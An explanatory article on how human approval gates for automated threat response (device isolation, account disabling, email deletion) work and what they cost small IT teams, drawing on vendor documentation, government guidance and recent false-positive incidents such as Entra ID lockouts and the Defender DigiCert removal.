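# Human approval of automated threat response: how it works and what it costs small IT teams

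## What automated threat response is and who runs it in a small organisation

Automated threat response is software that takes a defensive action itself after it detects a suspected attack. These response actions can include cutting a computer off from the network, disabling a user's account, blocking an internet address or deleting an email, and the software can take them at any hour. Its main attraction is speed. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, lists keeping pace with attackers who automate their own work as a benefit. It also warns that badly configured software can mistake ordinary work for an attack and interrupt the organisation's own services.

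Because of that risk, many organisations add an approval gate, a step at which the software must wait for a person, called the approver, to agree before it takes the response action. A large organisation may have approvers on duty day and night in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that works full-time on detecting and responding to attacks. In a firm with three IT staff, the approver is probably someone who also handles everyday IT support and is asleep at night.

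### One alert, from detection to response

An employee of a small firm downloads a free program and runs it on a work laptop. The program is a password stealer. It copies the passwords and session cookies (small files that keep a user signed in to a website) saved in the web browser and starts sending them to a server the attacker controls.

The laptop carries endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. An endpoint is a device on a network, such as a laptop, a phone or a server. *M-22-01* (2021), a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, describes EDR as combining real-time continuous monitoring and collection of endpoint data with rules-based automated response and analysis. A small program on the laptop records which other programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact, and compares this activity with the patterns of known attacks. An unfamiliar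 program has just opened the file where the browser keeps its passwords. This matches a known attack pattern, so the EDR software raises an alert, a notice that some activity looks like an attack.

An alert can be mistaken. *False Positive*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes the definition "Incorrectly classifying benign activity as malicious." Suppose the firm's own IT staff had run a tool that reads the same browser file to move an employee's passwords to a new laptop. An alert about that tool would be a false positive, and somebody would spend a few minutes reading it. If the software then disconnected the laptop, that would also be a wrong action, meaning a response action against legitimate activity.

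The alert starts a playbook, a written sequence of steps that software follows for that kind of alert. (Security staff also use the word for instructions that people carry out by hand.) For the laptop, the playbook first gathers context. It might look up who uses the machine and search for sign-ins to the employee's accounts from unusual places. It might also check the suspicious program's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, against lists of known malware.

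Larger organisations often use a separate platform for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), which applies their playbooks to incoming alerts and sends commands to other tools, such as firewalls and EDR. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that configuring SOAR may require security professionals, platform engineers, developers, and legal or compliance advisers, and says it is usually unsuitable for an organisation without an experienced security team. A small firm is more likely to get automated response as a feature of the EDR product it already pays for, or as part of an outside service.

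Once the playbook has its context, it reaches the response action. If there is an approval gate, the software sends a request and waits. Otherwise it immediately isolates the laptop from the network, so the password stealer can send nothing more and the attacker can no longer control the machine remotely. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's standard guide to the subject, calls this containment, which means preventing an incident from expanding. It distinguishes containment from eradication, the later work of removing malware and closing the way in. Isolation leaves the password stealer on the disk and cannot recover passwords already sent. Someone still has to remove the program, change the employee's passwords and end any sessions that the stolen cookies keep open before reconnecting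 the laptop.

Microsoft has published the timings of a real device isolation. At QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC, a user opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more malware. Microsoft's Defender software raised its first alerts at 09:23:20. It took 102 seconds to correlate them and select an action, started the isolation playbook 14 seconds later, and disconnected the device from the network 12 seconds after that. The whole process took 128 seconds and involved no human. That total can't be taken as typical, because this was a different kind of attack from the password stealer and Microsoft picked the case to present a new feature. The breakdown is still useful because it shows that most of the time went on working out whether and how to act, and very little on the disconnection itself.

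### Common response actions

Isolation is one of perhaps half a dozen actions a small organisation is likely to have. They differ a good deal in what they interrupt and how cleanly an administrator can reverse them.

| Response action | What it interrupts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Nearly all traffic to and from the device, including the user's own online work | Send a release command; some products also release the device after a set time |
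| Restrict which programs may run | Every program outside an approved set, on that device | Remove the restriction |
| Stop and quarantine a file | The running program; the file moves to locked storage | Restore the file from quarantine |
| Block an address, a website or a file fingerprint | Contact with it, or use of it, on every device the block covers | Delete the entry from the block list |
| Disable an account | New sign-ins, by the attacker and by the account's owner | Enable the account again |
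| Revoke credentials (end sessions, force a new password) | Use of the stolen password and cookies | No true undo; the owner sets a new password and signs in again |
| Delete an email | The chance that more recipients open it | Restore it from quarantine or backup, if a copy exists |

Software makers tend to pair each command with one that reverses it. Cisco and Ping Identity both sell products that can send instructions to Microsoft Defender. Cisco's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* integration has built-in actions to isolate or release a machine and to block or unblock an indicator (an address, website or file fingerprint with a known link to attacks). Ping Identity's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Connector* has one command that restricts which apps may run and another that removes the restriction.

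A small team's licence determines which of these it has. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* listed only four manual actions for the cheaper Plan 1 of Defender for Endpoint: running an antivirus scan, isolating a device, stopping and quarantining a file, and adding an indicator to block or allow a file. Defender for Business, the edition for smaller firms, did not yet include the file quarantine.

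Isolation does not cut a device off completely. According to Microsoft's *Explain device actions*, an isolated device stays connected to the Defender service, which continues to monitor it. On most versions of Windows 10, an administrator can also choose to keep Outlook and Teams working, so the employee can read a message explaining the isolation. The automatic isolation that Microsoft used at QNET applies only to workstations and expires after a time unless someone lifts it earlier.

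Lifting a device's isolation normally takes a single command, which other software can send through the interface described in Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API*. Sometimes the command does not get through. *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support article from the security company Red Canary, advises restarting the machine first. If that fails on a Windows machine, an administrator downloads a release script that works only for that device, transfers it to the device and runs it there. Because the device has no normal network connection, somebody may have to bring the file on a USB stick, which is much harder when the employee works from home two hours away than when they are in the office.

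Reversing an action does not undo its consequences. An employee who gets their laptop back at five o'clock has still lost an afternoon of work, and a customer whose order email disappeared may have bought from another company.

### The small IT team

A small IT team is one to about ten people who run all of an organisation's IT. None of them works full-time on security or works night shifts. They deal with security alerts in between setting up laptops, renewing software licences and resetting passwords.

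The nearest official figures come from the UK and count the people who look after cyber security rather than IT staff. *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), draws on a telephone survey that Ipsos ran between August and November 2023. Of the 930 businesses behind the team-size figures, 46% had one person running or managing cyber security, and the median was two. Among charities, 35% had one person in this role. Public sector organisations had a median of three.

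In the same survey, 84% of businesses had added the security role to an existing job that was not about security, and 90% covered it informally, without making it part of anyone's job description. "There is too much work for one person," an interviewee at a public body with at least 250 employees told the researchers.

The 46% needs some care because micro businesses, those with fewer than ten employees, make up 81% of UK businesses, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*. Many of them have no IT staff, and the one person who handles security may well be the owner. Medium businesses, with 50 to 249 employees, are a better match for the small IT team. Among medium and large businesses, the median was around three people handling security, and security was a formal part of the job in only 28% of medium firms and 41% of large ones. These last figures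 are rough, since the survey reached just 121 medium and 48 large businesses. Headcount does not show who covers nights, but three people with other duties cannot realistically keep watch round the clock.

The 2023 numbers are still the latest on team size. DSIT's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) left out that question for organisations outside the security industry, partly to shorten the survey and partly because the answers had changed little from year to year. Its fieldwork, in the second half of 2024, found that 49% of businesses struggled with basic tasks such as setting up a firewall or detecting malware. Specialists who could do this work are scarce. The security company Socura estimates that there is one cyber security professional for every 68 UK businesses, according to ITPro's *‘Really positive signs’: UK cyber jobs have tripled since 2021*.

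Most businesses have not decided in advance who does what during an attack. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), based on interviews from August to December 2025, reports that 39% of businesses had assigned incident roles to particular people. It also reports that 25% had a formal incident response plan, rising to 57% among medium businesses. An approval gate depends on this preparation, because a request to disconnect a laptop has to reach someone who knows the decision is theirs.

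Some small teams buy managed detection and response (MDR), an outside service that watches their systems at all hours and can respond to attacks. Gartner's *Market Guide for Managed Detection and Response* defines it as security operations centre (SOC) functions that a provider delivers remotely. *What is MDR*, a page by the MDR vendor Sophos, describes three kinds of provider: those that manage the whole response, those that share it with the in-house team, and those that only send alerts and advice. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the contract spell out the provider's authority to act.

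It is hard to say how many small teams have MDR. DSIT found that 44% of micro businesses had an external cyber security provider in 2025, up from 39% a year earlier, and in the 2024 skills survey 31% of all businesses outsourced some part of their security. Either figure could include a contractor who maintains the firewall and works only office hours.

### Three positions on approval

Official guidance leaves the choice about approval open. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment, and recommend that staff also be able to select containment actions by hand. Practitioners fall into roughly three camps. The first would have the playbook wait for someone on the IT team to agree every time before it isolates the employee's laptop. The second would have the software isolate the laptop immediately, and have a person check the evidence later and release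 the machine if the alert was false. The third gives standing authorisation, or permission in advance, for response actions that would do little harm if wrong, and requires approval for the rest. A firm that follows this third approach might let the software isolate any employee's laptop at any hour but require a person's agreement before it disconnects the payroll server.

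## How an approval gate works, step by step

An approval gate is a single step in a playbook, but it relies on the steps before and after it. The playbook first gathers evidence and sends a request, which the approver accepts or refuses. If nobody answers, a timeout rule determines the outcome. If the action is to go ahead, the software should check that the situation has not changed, carry out the action, record what happened and leave a way to reverse it. If one of these steps is missing, the gate can fail even when the approver makes the right choice.

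### A gate in front of isolation

LimaCharlie's *Human-in-the-Loop Response Automation* is a tutorial with complete code for one such gate. LimaCharlie sells a security platform that can isolate computers. The tutorial's playbook responds to credential dumping, in which an attacker copies passwords and other sign-in details out of a computer's memory. It works like this:

1. A program called mimikatz.exe, procdump.exe or pypykatz.exe starts on a computer. A detection rule matches the file name and records an alert.
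2. The rule sends a message to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat service. The message names the computer and the program, and has one button to approve isolation and another to deny it.
3. A limit of one request per computer per hour stops a program that keeps restarting from filling the channel.
4. If nobody presses a button within 10 minutes, the platform counts the request as denied.
5. After an approval, the playbook isolates the computer. After a denial or a timeout, it tags the computer for monitoring for 24 hours.

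With the 10-minute timeout and the one-hour limit, the platform can't send a new request for a computer until 50 minutes after the last one expires. Suppose a request goes out at 3:00 and times out at 3:10, and the attacker starts another of the three programs at 3:20. The platform records a second alert but can't send another request until 4:00, because the limit applies to the computer, whichever program set off the alert. An approver who wakes up at 3:30 would have to isolate the computer by hand.

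### Trigger, evidence and request

The trigger determines which events reach the approver. Matching on a file name is crude because an attacker can rename the file so that no request goes out. It also catches legitimate use, since administrators run procdump, a diagnostic tool, for ordinary reasons. LimaCharlie calls its rule a simplified illustration and suggests adding other signs, such as the command that started the program or the file's fingerprint.

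Next the playbook gathers evidence, usually without disturbing anyone. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* recommends pausing for approval immediately before the first step that increases the impact on the system. Any earlier, the approver would have little evidence to judge by, and once the action has run it is too late to stop it.

Elastic makes search and monitoring software, and its example is a technical fault rather than an attack. One server in an online shop keeps using out-of-date prices. The workflow collects up to ten matching error records from the last 30 minutes, has an AI agent analyse the fault, and saves the analysis in a case file. It then stops at a step called "waitForInput" until a person fills in a short form.

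LimaCharlie's Slack message contains much less. An approver who reads that procdump.exe has started on a laptop still has to find out who ran it and why. *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, published by Tines, which sells workflow automation, warns that a request with only an alert number and a severity score leads to a second investigation. The approver has to open other tools and collect evidence the playbook could have collected first.

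In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built for schools and universities and tested with 30 simulated alerts on a single computer. Processing took an average of 33 seconds per alert, most of it for a very small language model to write advice for the administrator.

The language model's advice was not worth the half-minute it took. In a separate comparison of ten invented cases, each run three times, fixed rules and prewritten notes passed every automatic check in all 30 runs. With the language model added, 18 of the 30 runs passed. A larger model might well do better. But for a familiar kind of alert, a small team could start with a prewritten note, which takes almost no time to look up.

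Elastic lists five things that an approval request should include: the decision to make, the evidence for it, the exact target, the expected effect and its reach, and what happens if the approver refuses or does nothing. For the password stealer from the previous section, the evidence could be that an unknown program on a named salesperson's laptop read the browser's password file at 14:02 and then contacted an unfamiliar address. The proposed action would be to isolate only that laptop, with a warning that email and Teams will stop working, and the request would expire at 14:12. Approving a vaguer request, such as "contain the threat", could authorise more than the approver intended.

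### The approver and the decision

The request has to reach someone who has the authority to decide, understands the consequences and has permission to answer in the software. Tines suggests sending serious incidents to senior analysts and access requests to the system's owner. A team of three doesn't have these separate roles, so its problem is more often whether the person on call has the right permissions.

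RSKadish, in the Microsoft support forum post *Can't find correct RBAC permissions to approve AIR actions*, had given staff a custom role whose description included approving pending actions. The staff got an error when they tried to approve the deletion of some emails. Only Microsoft's much broader Security Administrator role worked, and another user confirmed that this action required it. It's better to find such problems before a real incident, and LimaCharlie's tutorial includes a command that sends a test request.

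The decision is simple in all three products that publish a worked example. Splunk sells software for log analysis and security automation. Its *Building a SOAR playbook for user-initiated approval of automation* divides the decision into formatting a message, prompting for a yes or no, choosing which branch to follow and acting on it. Splunk suggests using the prompt either temporarily, while a team is testing a playbook, or permanently. Elastic's form has one required yes-or-no field and an optional notes field.

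The products differ more in where the approver answers. LimaCharlie's buttons appear in Slack, and the same playbook can use Microsoft Teams, Telegram, email or a web page instead. Elastic's approver normally opens the workflow in Kibana, the company's web console. Splunk's article mostly covers passing the answer between two Splunk products, because analysts may investigate in one while the playbook runs in the other. The article predates version 8.0 of Enterprise Security, which brought the two together, and it points users of newer versions to another method. For an approver who is away from their desk, a button in a chat app is far easier to use than a security console.

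### Where the approval delay comes from

Approval delay is the time between the software's request and the approver's decision. An attacker has more time than that to act, because evidence is gathered before the request and the response is carried out after the decision. The delay has four parts, and each needs a different remedy.

**Notification** is the time until the request reaches a person. A chat message can make a phone buzz within seconds, but a list in a web console reaches only those who open it, and even an open page may be out of date. Microsoft's *AIR Investigation Experience Improvements* (2026) announced that the company's page of email investigations would no longer refresh automatically and would get a manual refresh button.

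**Waiting for someone to be available** can take far longer. Sittadel, a security provider, publishes a procedure in which analysts check twice a day for email actions awaiting approval, at times such as 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. On that schedule, a request that arrives just after the afternoon check waits almost 18 hours, however clear the evidence.

**Queueing** begins when the approver is at work but has other requests to handle first. Huynh and colleagues showed the effect with software. When eight alerts shared a language model that could handle one at a time, the longest wait for the model was almost two minutes. A lone approver with eight requests has the same problem, but people take longer and are interrupted by phone calls. LimaCharlie's hourly limit keeps the queue shorter by holding back repeats. Once a team has more than a few pending requests, Elastic recommends showing them in a single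 view with their age, owner, severity and target, because paused workflows otherwise build up unnoticed.

**Reading and deciding** takes less time when the request includes complete evidence, which may save the approver several minutes of searching. Better evidence doesn't shorten the wait when everyone is asleep, so a small team that wants faster approvals at night has to change who receives the request or what happens when nobody answers.

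### When nobody answers

Suppose LimaCharlie's rule sends its request at 3:00 on a Sunday morning, and the firm's three IT staff won't look at their screens until 8:00 on Monday. No one answers within 10 minutes.

The tutorial's rule **refuses**, so the computer stays online. That is the right result if an administrator's scheduled diagnostic job set off the alert, but if the attack is real, the attacker has 29 hours before anyone looks. The monitoring tag offers little protection in the meantime because it is only a label that nothing else in the tutorial uses. It also expires at 3:10 on Monday, almost five hours before the staff arrive. The original alert stays on record for them to find.

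A rule that **proceeds** isolates the computer at 3:10 without a human decision, so the gate only delays isolation by 10 minutes. If the attack is real, the attacker then loses the connection. If the alert was false, the harm depends on the machine. A laptop in a closed office can be offline all Sunday without anyone noticing, but a server that takes orders for a web shop could lose a day's sales.

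Vendors disagree about whether a workflow should proceed when nobody responds. Elastic warns teams not to "convert silence into approval". Tines would let a workflow proceed by itself for low-risk decisions if it logs this prominently. Some administration software already has the option. CoreView's *Edit remediation settings* describes a switch that moves a task to its next action when an approval times out. However, CoreView uses it for Microsoft 365 housekeeping, such as dealing with inactive users who still hold licences, and measures the time limit in days.

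A rule that **passes the request on** sends it to another person. In a team of three, that person is probably asleep too and will miss the request unless it comes as a phone call loud enough to wake them. LimaCharlie suggests sending a second request to a management channel with a shorter time limit, then isolating the computer automatically if nobody answers. The team still needs a final rule, to refuse or to proceed, for when the last person doesn't answer. An outside MDR service at the end of the chain can solve this if its contract lets it decide.

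Some gates, such as Elastic's "waitForInput" step, wait indefinitely unless the workflow's author sets a limit. That limit covers the entire run (30 minutes in Elastic's example), so a slow analysis leaves the approver less time to answer. Without a limit, the Sunday request would still be open on Monday morning, and someone clearing the queue could approve it on evidence 29 hours old. Tines calls this a silent stall because the waiting workflow produces no error and alerts nobody else.

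For a team with no night shift, the timeout rule will determine the outcome of most requests that arrive at night. The team should choose this rule at least as carefully as it chooses the approver, and set it separately for a laptop and for the server that runs the shop.

### From approval to action

By the time an approver agrees, the facts may have changed. A colleague may already have cleaned the laptop, or the network may have given the suspicious address to a different device. Huynh and colleagues designed their prototype for campus networks, where many people can share one address and a mistaken block could cut them all off. Their software compares the address with a list of protected addresses when the alert arrives, and again just before it changes the firewall. If an administrator adds the address to the list while the request is waiting, the second check prevents the block.

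LimaCharlie's playbook has no such check and isolates the computer as soon as it receives the approval, but its 10-minute limit keeps the risk small. Elastic's example also goes straight from approval to action and relies on a 30-minute limit to keep out old requests. A team needs the second check more if its requests can stay open longer.

An approved action can still fail. The firewall may reject the command, the access key may lack the necessary permission, or the laptop may be switched off. Microsoft queues actions for devices it can't reach and runs them when the devices come back online. An approval at 6 p.m. on Friday may therefore not take effect until Monday, when the employee opens the laptop.

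Huynh and colleagues store the administrator's decision separately from the technical result. If the administrator approves a block and the firewall returns an error, the decision remains "approved" and the execution shows a failure. With a single status for both, the team might mistake the failure for a refusal or assume that the approved block is in place. LimaCharlie's sample code comes close to the second mistake, because it sends the isolation command and then reports the computer as isolated without first confirming that the network connection is gone.

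Elastic's workflow checks the result afterwards by searching again for the error that started the process. However, one of its sample chat messages says the cache has been cleared, and the only condition for sending that message is that the approver said yes. A team that copies either example should add a step that checks the device itself.

If the response software restarts after sending a command but before receiving the result, its records don't show whether the action took place, and repeating the action might create a duplicate firewall rule. Huynh and colleagues' prototype therefore checks the firewall for the expected rule. If the rule is there, the software marks the incident as complete. Otherwise it puts the incident on hold until a person has examined it.

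Both cases worked as intended in the researchers' tests, and the approval step passed all ten of its tests. The tests used predefined laboratory scenarios, and no administrators used the system in their daily work. In a small firm, an incident on hold would add to the items already waiting for the same few people.

### Record and reversal

The record should let a colleague reconstruct the decision later. Tines recommends saving the evidence as the approver saw it, the decision, its time and the approver's name. A job title is not enough if several people share it. Elastic also recommends recording which branch of the workflow ran and what the action and the later check returned. However, in one chat message in Elastic's own sample, "Approved by" is followed by the approver's free-text notes instead of a name.

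A record also has to distinguish a refusal from a missing answer, so that the team can tell whether someone judged an alert false or nobody responded. LimaCharlie's playbook receives the approver's username, or the word "timeout" if no one answered. But the platform passes on a timeout as a denial, so the sample code, as written, fills in the reason field with "denied" in both cases. A count of refusals based on that field alone would include timeouts.

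This kind of record-keeping is becoming a standard feature. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), a round-up of November announcements, reports that playbooks are generally available inside Defender and that audit logs for automation are in preview.

The last step is reversing the action, which is easy to leave out because the playbook seems to have finished. LimaCharlie's tutorial has no step that releases the computer, so it stays isolated until somebody releases it. Huynh and colleagues give their firewall rules a time limit, so blocks expire automatically. The limit protects a small team that forgets to undo a mistaken block, but it could also let an attacker back in if nobody has investigated by then.

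### Approval settings in Microsoft Defender

Many small firms will first encounter an approval gate as a product setting, without ever writing a playbook. Microsoft Defender has had such settings for years in its automated investigation and response (AIR) feature. After an alert, AIR examines the files and programs involved and classifies each one as malicious, suspicious or harmless. A setting called the automation level then determines whether Defender acts immediately or waits for approval.

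The table combines Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* with the more detailed rules in Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*. The table describes Defender for Endpoint, the product for computers and servers, as it worked until September 2026.

| Automation level | What Defender does with a malicious file | Who has it by default |
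|---|---|---|
| Full | Acts immediately | All Defender for Business customers; Defender for Endpoint customers who joined on or after 16 August 2020 |
| Semi, all folders | Waits for approval | Defender for Endpoint customers who joined before that date |
| Semi, core folders | Waits if the file is in a system folder, such as the Windows folder; otherwise acts | No one |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | Acts if the file is in a temporary folder, such as the user's downloads; otherwise waits | No one |
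| No automated response | Does not investigate, so it neither acts nor asks | No one |

The two Defender for Endpoint defaults apply to customers who have never created device groups with their own settings. At all three "semi" levels, Defender also waits for approval when it classifies a file as only suspicious. Defender for Business customers can't change their level, so a small firm with that edition has no approval gate for these actions.

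The levels cover actions such as quarantining a file, stopping a program or service, and removing a scheduled task. They do not cover isolation, so even a firm on full automation can't assume Defender will disconnect the employee's laptop. Automatic isolation is a separate feature, which Microsoft released as a preview in May 2026.

A request that nobody answers expires after seven days, and Defender then treats it as refused. *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), by the IT provider Everywan, points out that if a firm joined in 2018 and never changed its settings, Defender may have spent years detecting malicious files, proposing to remove them and dropping each proposal a week later. Everywan sells managed security services and acknowledges this interest, and it does not say how many firms are in this position. But the mechanism follows from Microsoft's documentation, which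 still listed the five levels and the seven-day expiry when Everywan checked it on 31 August 2026.

The product changed a few days later. According to Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), Defender for Endpoint would stop running AIR as a separate investigation in early September. The antivirus protection now handles detection and response automatically, and administrators can no longer start an AIR investigation by hand or from a script. Microsoft did not explain in the notice what would happen to the "semi" levels or to actions already awaiting approval. A team that chose one of those levels to get an approval gate should test whether requests still arrive.

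Another new feature, vulnerability shielding, temporarily protects systems that lack a security update. From the start, it applies its controls during an attack without waiting for a person's approval. Microsoft announced in November 2026 that the feature would be on by default.

For email, by contrast, Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* states that actions in Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 require approval by default. A firm can get Plan 2, the more advanced of Microsoft's email security plans, with an E5 licence or buy it separately. Actions that need approval include deleting messages and turning off mail forwarding to outside addresses. These requests also lapse after a week, according to Microsoft's *Review and manage remediation actions in Office 365*. The September change does not affect them.

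Since 2025, administrators have been able to authorise some deletions in advance. Defender groups messages that contain the same malicious file or link, and an administrator can let it delete these groups without further approval. Handsontek's *Auto-remediation of malicious similarity clusters in AIR* (2025) reports that Microsoft extended the option to similar malicious messages in December 2025. Appel, who writes about Microsoft's security products, gives the example of messages with the same subject line and sender domain.

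Both options are off by default, and a group of more than 10,000 messages always needs human approval. The deletion is soft, so an administrator can restore the messages until the mailbox's retention period ends.

The two sets of defaults are easy to confuse. Zeynep-2956 (2025) asked on Microsoft's forum why some email deletions still waited for approval when every device was on full automation (*Issues with "Pending Actions" in Microsoft Defender XDR Despite Full Remediation Setting*). The likely reason is that the device setting doesn't affect email. In a firm that uses both products with their default settings, Defender could remove a malicious file from a laptop at 3 a.m. on Sunday without approval, but the email that delivered it might stay in other employees' inboxes until somebody approved its deletion, unless another filter had already caught it.

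## The case for approval before every disruptive action

People who want approval before every disruptive action are concerned first about the employee who loses an afternoon of work to a mistaken action they had no say in. They accept software gathering evidence on its own at any hour, but they want it to get a person's approval before it interrupts anyone's work.

In its isolation tutorial, LimaCharlie calls automated isolation "effective but disruptive", because an administrator using a legitimate tool can trigger the same alert as an attacker, as can a red team (testers a firm hires to attack its own systems). The company argues that asking a person first avoids isolating machines by mistake and still allows a fast response when the threat is real. Microsoft's default setting for deleting emails follows a similar principle.

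Staff can respond quickly to approval requests only when someone is available, which in a firm with three IT staff means roughly office hours. Outside those hours, the case for approval has to be based on the harm that wrong actions do.

### Lost work, and how much of it comes back

If software took a disruptive action after every alert, most of those actions would be wrong, because real attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a firm's computers start 100,000 programs in a week, and one of them is a password stealer. A detector that catches 99% of malicious programs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 100 false alerts and almost certainly one true alert. Isolating a computer after each alert would be a mistake about 99% of the time.

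*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. That figure makes automation look worse than it is, because a sensible playbook acts only on the most reliable detections. If the detector in the example wrongly flagged 0.001% of harmless programs, it would raise about one false alert for each true one. About half of the isolations would still be wrong, but there would be only one or two a week.

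In April 2025, false alerts locked people at many organisations out of their Entra ID accounts at once. Entra ID is Microsoft's sign-in service for businesses, and it can block a user whose password appears to have leaked. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) quotes Microsoft's explanation. On 18 April the company found that it had been logging some users' refresh tokens, the codes that keep an app signed in, when it should have logged only information about the tokens. It cancelled them as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone had gained unauthorised access to the tokens.

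Microsoft's explanation gives no count of locked accounts. *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* (Apostol, 2025) draws on administrators' forum posts. In those posts, one service provider reported about a third of its accounts locked, and another reported more than 20,000 alerts. The Office 365 IT Pros article reports that its writer had just one blocked account.

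Even the date is uncertain, and Microsoft's looks a day late. Microsoft placed the alerts in a five-hour window early on Sunday 20 April, but the article dates the first change to the blocked account to 05:01 UTC on Saturday 19 April. Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) dates the start to the evening of 18 April, which matches the article's time when converted to west coast time in North America.

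Restoring a single account was easy. The article's author reset the password through a self-service page, and BleepingComputer reported that administrators could also mark a user as safe. Microsoft's explanation does not give a time by which everyone could sign in again. For a small team, the number of accounts to restore matters most. If a firm of 60 people lost a third of its accounts and each took five minutes to restore, one administrator would spend 100 minutes of a holiday weekend restoring them.

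An approval gate would have kept those users signed in until somebody looked at the alerts. It might not have helped after that, because the approver would have seen a leaked-credentials warning from Microsoft itself. The article describes one person who suspected a false alarm but still changed the password to be safe. With no approver at work on a Saturday, a rule that rejects unanswered requests would have produced the right result only by luck, since it would also have left a thief signed in if the leak had been real.

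Disruption from a mistaken response action can continue after the action is reversed. This weakens the argument, made by supporters of automation, that most response actions are reversible and so a mistake lasts only until someone notices it. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). Google restored access at 22:29 UTC, 19 minutes after Railway's monitoring detected the first failures, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Disks, computers and network connections all needed separate recovery.

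The failure spread even after Google had lifted the suspension. Railway also ran applications on Amazon's cloud and on its own hardware. These kept working at first, but they relied on Railway's systems at Google for network routes. Stored copies of the routes began to expire at 22:35, and these applications then became unreachable too. InfoQ (2026) quotes a customer who moved a business application to another provider because of the outage, after what the customer called too many earlier mishaps.

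Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ wrote about it, so a suspected attack may not have been the reason. The case is still a fair test of whether reversing an action ends the harm.

Far less depends on an employee's laptop than on Railway. If the laptop is isolated by mistake, the employee loses some working time until an administrator releases it. For a small team, lost work is therefore a weak reason to require approval before acting on ordinary laptops, especially at night, but a much stronger one for servers and for accounts that other software uses to sign in.

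### One bad rule, every machine

A person who misjudges one alert isolates one computer, but a faulty rule repeats its mistake on every computer it matches, possibly before anyone has understood the first case. According to TechRadar, the action that hit Railway was part of a wider automated sweep that also affected other Google Cloud customers without warning.

Microsoft Defender made a mistake of this kind after an update on 30 April 2026 changed the patterns it uses to recognise malware. One pattern matched DigiCert root certificates, which Windows uses to check that websites and programs come from their stated owners. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that Defender flagged the certificates as a Trojan and that some administrators found it had removed them. The damage came from this removal, a response action against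 suspected malware, rather than from the update itself. IT teams then had to work out whether they were facing a real attack or a broken detection.

Microsoft corrected the error within four days. On 4 May, DigiCert notified customers that the correction was available and should restore the missing certificates automatically (Hanspal, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*). The number of teams affected is unclear, since Underhill mentions only "some IT teams".

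A smaller error followed in September, when Defender's Safe Links feature classified ordinary Google links as malware and blocked people from their searches (WinFuture, *Safe Link spinnt*, 2026).

A team can limit this kind of damage by capping the number of automated actions. Suppose a firm with 60 laptops allows its software three isolations an hour. If a bad rule matches every laptop at midnight, the cap protects 57 of them for the first hour, but the software could still isolate 24 by 8 a.m. A better cap blocks every isolation after the third until a person resets it. The limit also has to suit the firm's size. A 60-person firm may never reach the 10,000-message threshold at which Microsoft requires approval for email deletions.

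A cap can also delay the response to a real attack, because a bad rule and a fast-spreading attack can both trigger many isolations at once. If malware reaches ten laptops at 2 a.m., the software isolates three and then waits for an administrator who is asleep. The team has to decide in advance whether it fears a bad rule or a fast-spreading attack more. Either way, the cap requires a person's approval only in unusual cases, so the danger of a bad rule is a much better reason to require approval for mass actions than for isolating a single laptop.

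Caps and gates help only customers who can add them. A firm on Defender for Business can't change Defender's automation level, so it probably couldn't have required approval before Defender removed the DigiCert certificates.

### What local staff know

Detection software has no record that the accountant runs an odd export tool at the end of each quarter, or that the firm is moving to a new email system this weekend. In its advice on outsourcing, the Australian Signals Directorate similarly says that outside providers can easily identify some activity that is always abnormal, but may miss subtler signs without detailed knowledge of the organisation's systems. It also wants security teams to have the authority to ask users about their behaviour.

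Asking the employee about the activity may be the best use of an approver's time. The employee can confirm in two minutes that they were moving their passwords to a new laptop, while an hour of reading logs might not settle the question. The approver should phone, because an attacker who controls the employee's account could answer a chat message.

A team can record much of its knowledge as exclusions, which are settings that stop the software from acting on a particular program, account or address. An administrator who is about to use a password-migration tool could exclude that exact file on two laptops until Friday. A broad exclusion is dangerous because, for example, excluding every file called procdump.exe would also protect any malware with that name. Ndichu and colleagues warn that blanket suppression rules create blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit.

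Exclusions also need maintenance. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to build a baseline, a record of normal activity on their network, and to review it regularly. Building one takes at least several weeks, and if an attacker is already inside, the baseline may include the attacker's activity. A firm with three IT staff is unlikely to do this thoroughly, but it can keep a short list of its own administrative tools and planned maintenance.

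Even a short written list works at any hour, which is an advantage over requiring approval. In a small team, only one person may know why the old accounts server behaves strangely. If that person is on holiday, the approval request goes to a colleague who may know little more than the alert contains. Approval still has an advantage when something happens that the list doesn't cover, provided the approver can reach the employee or colleague who can explain it.

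### Attackers who trigger the block themselves

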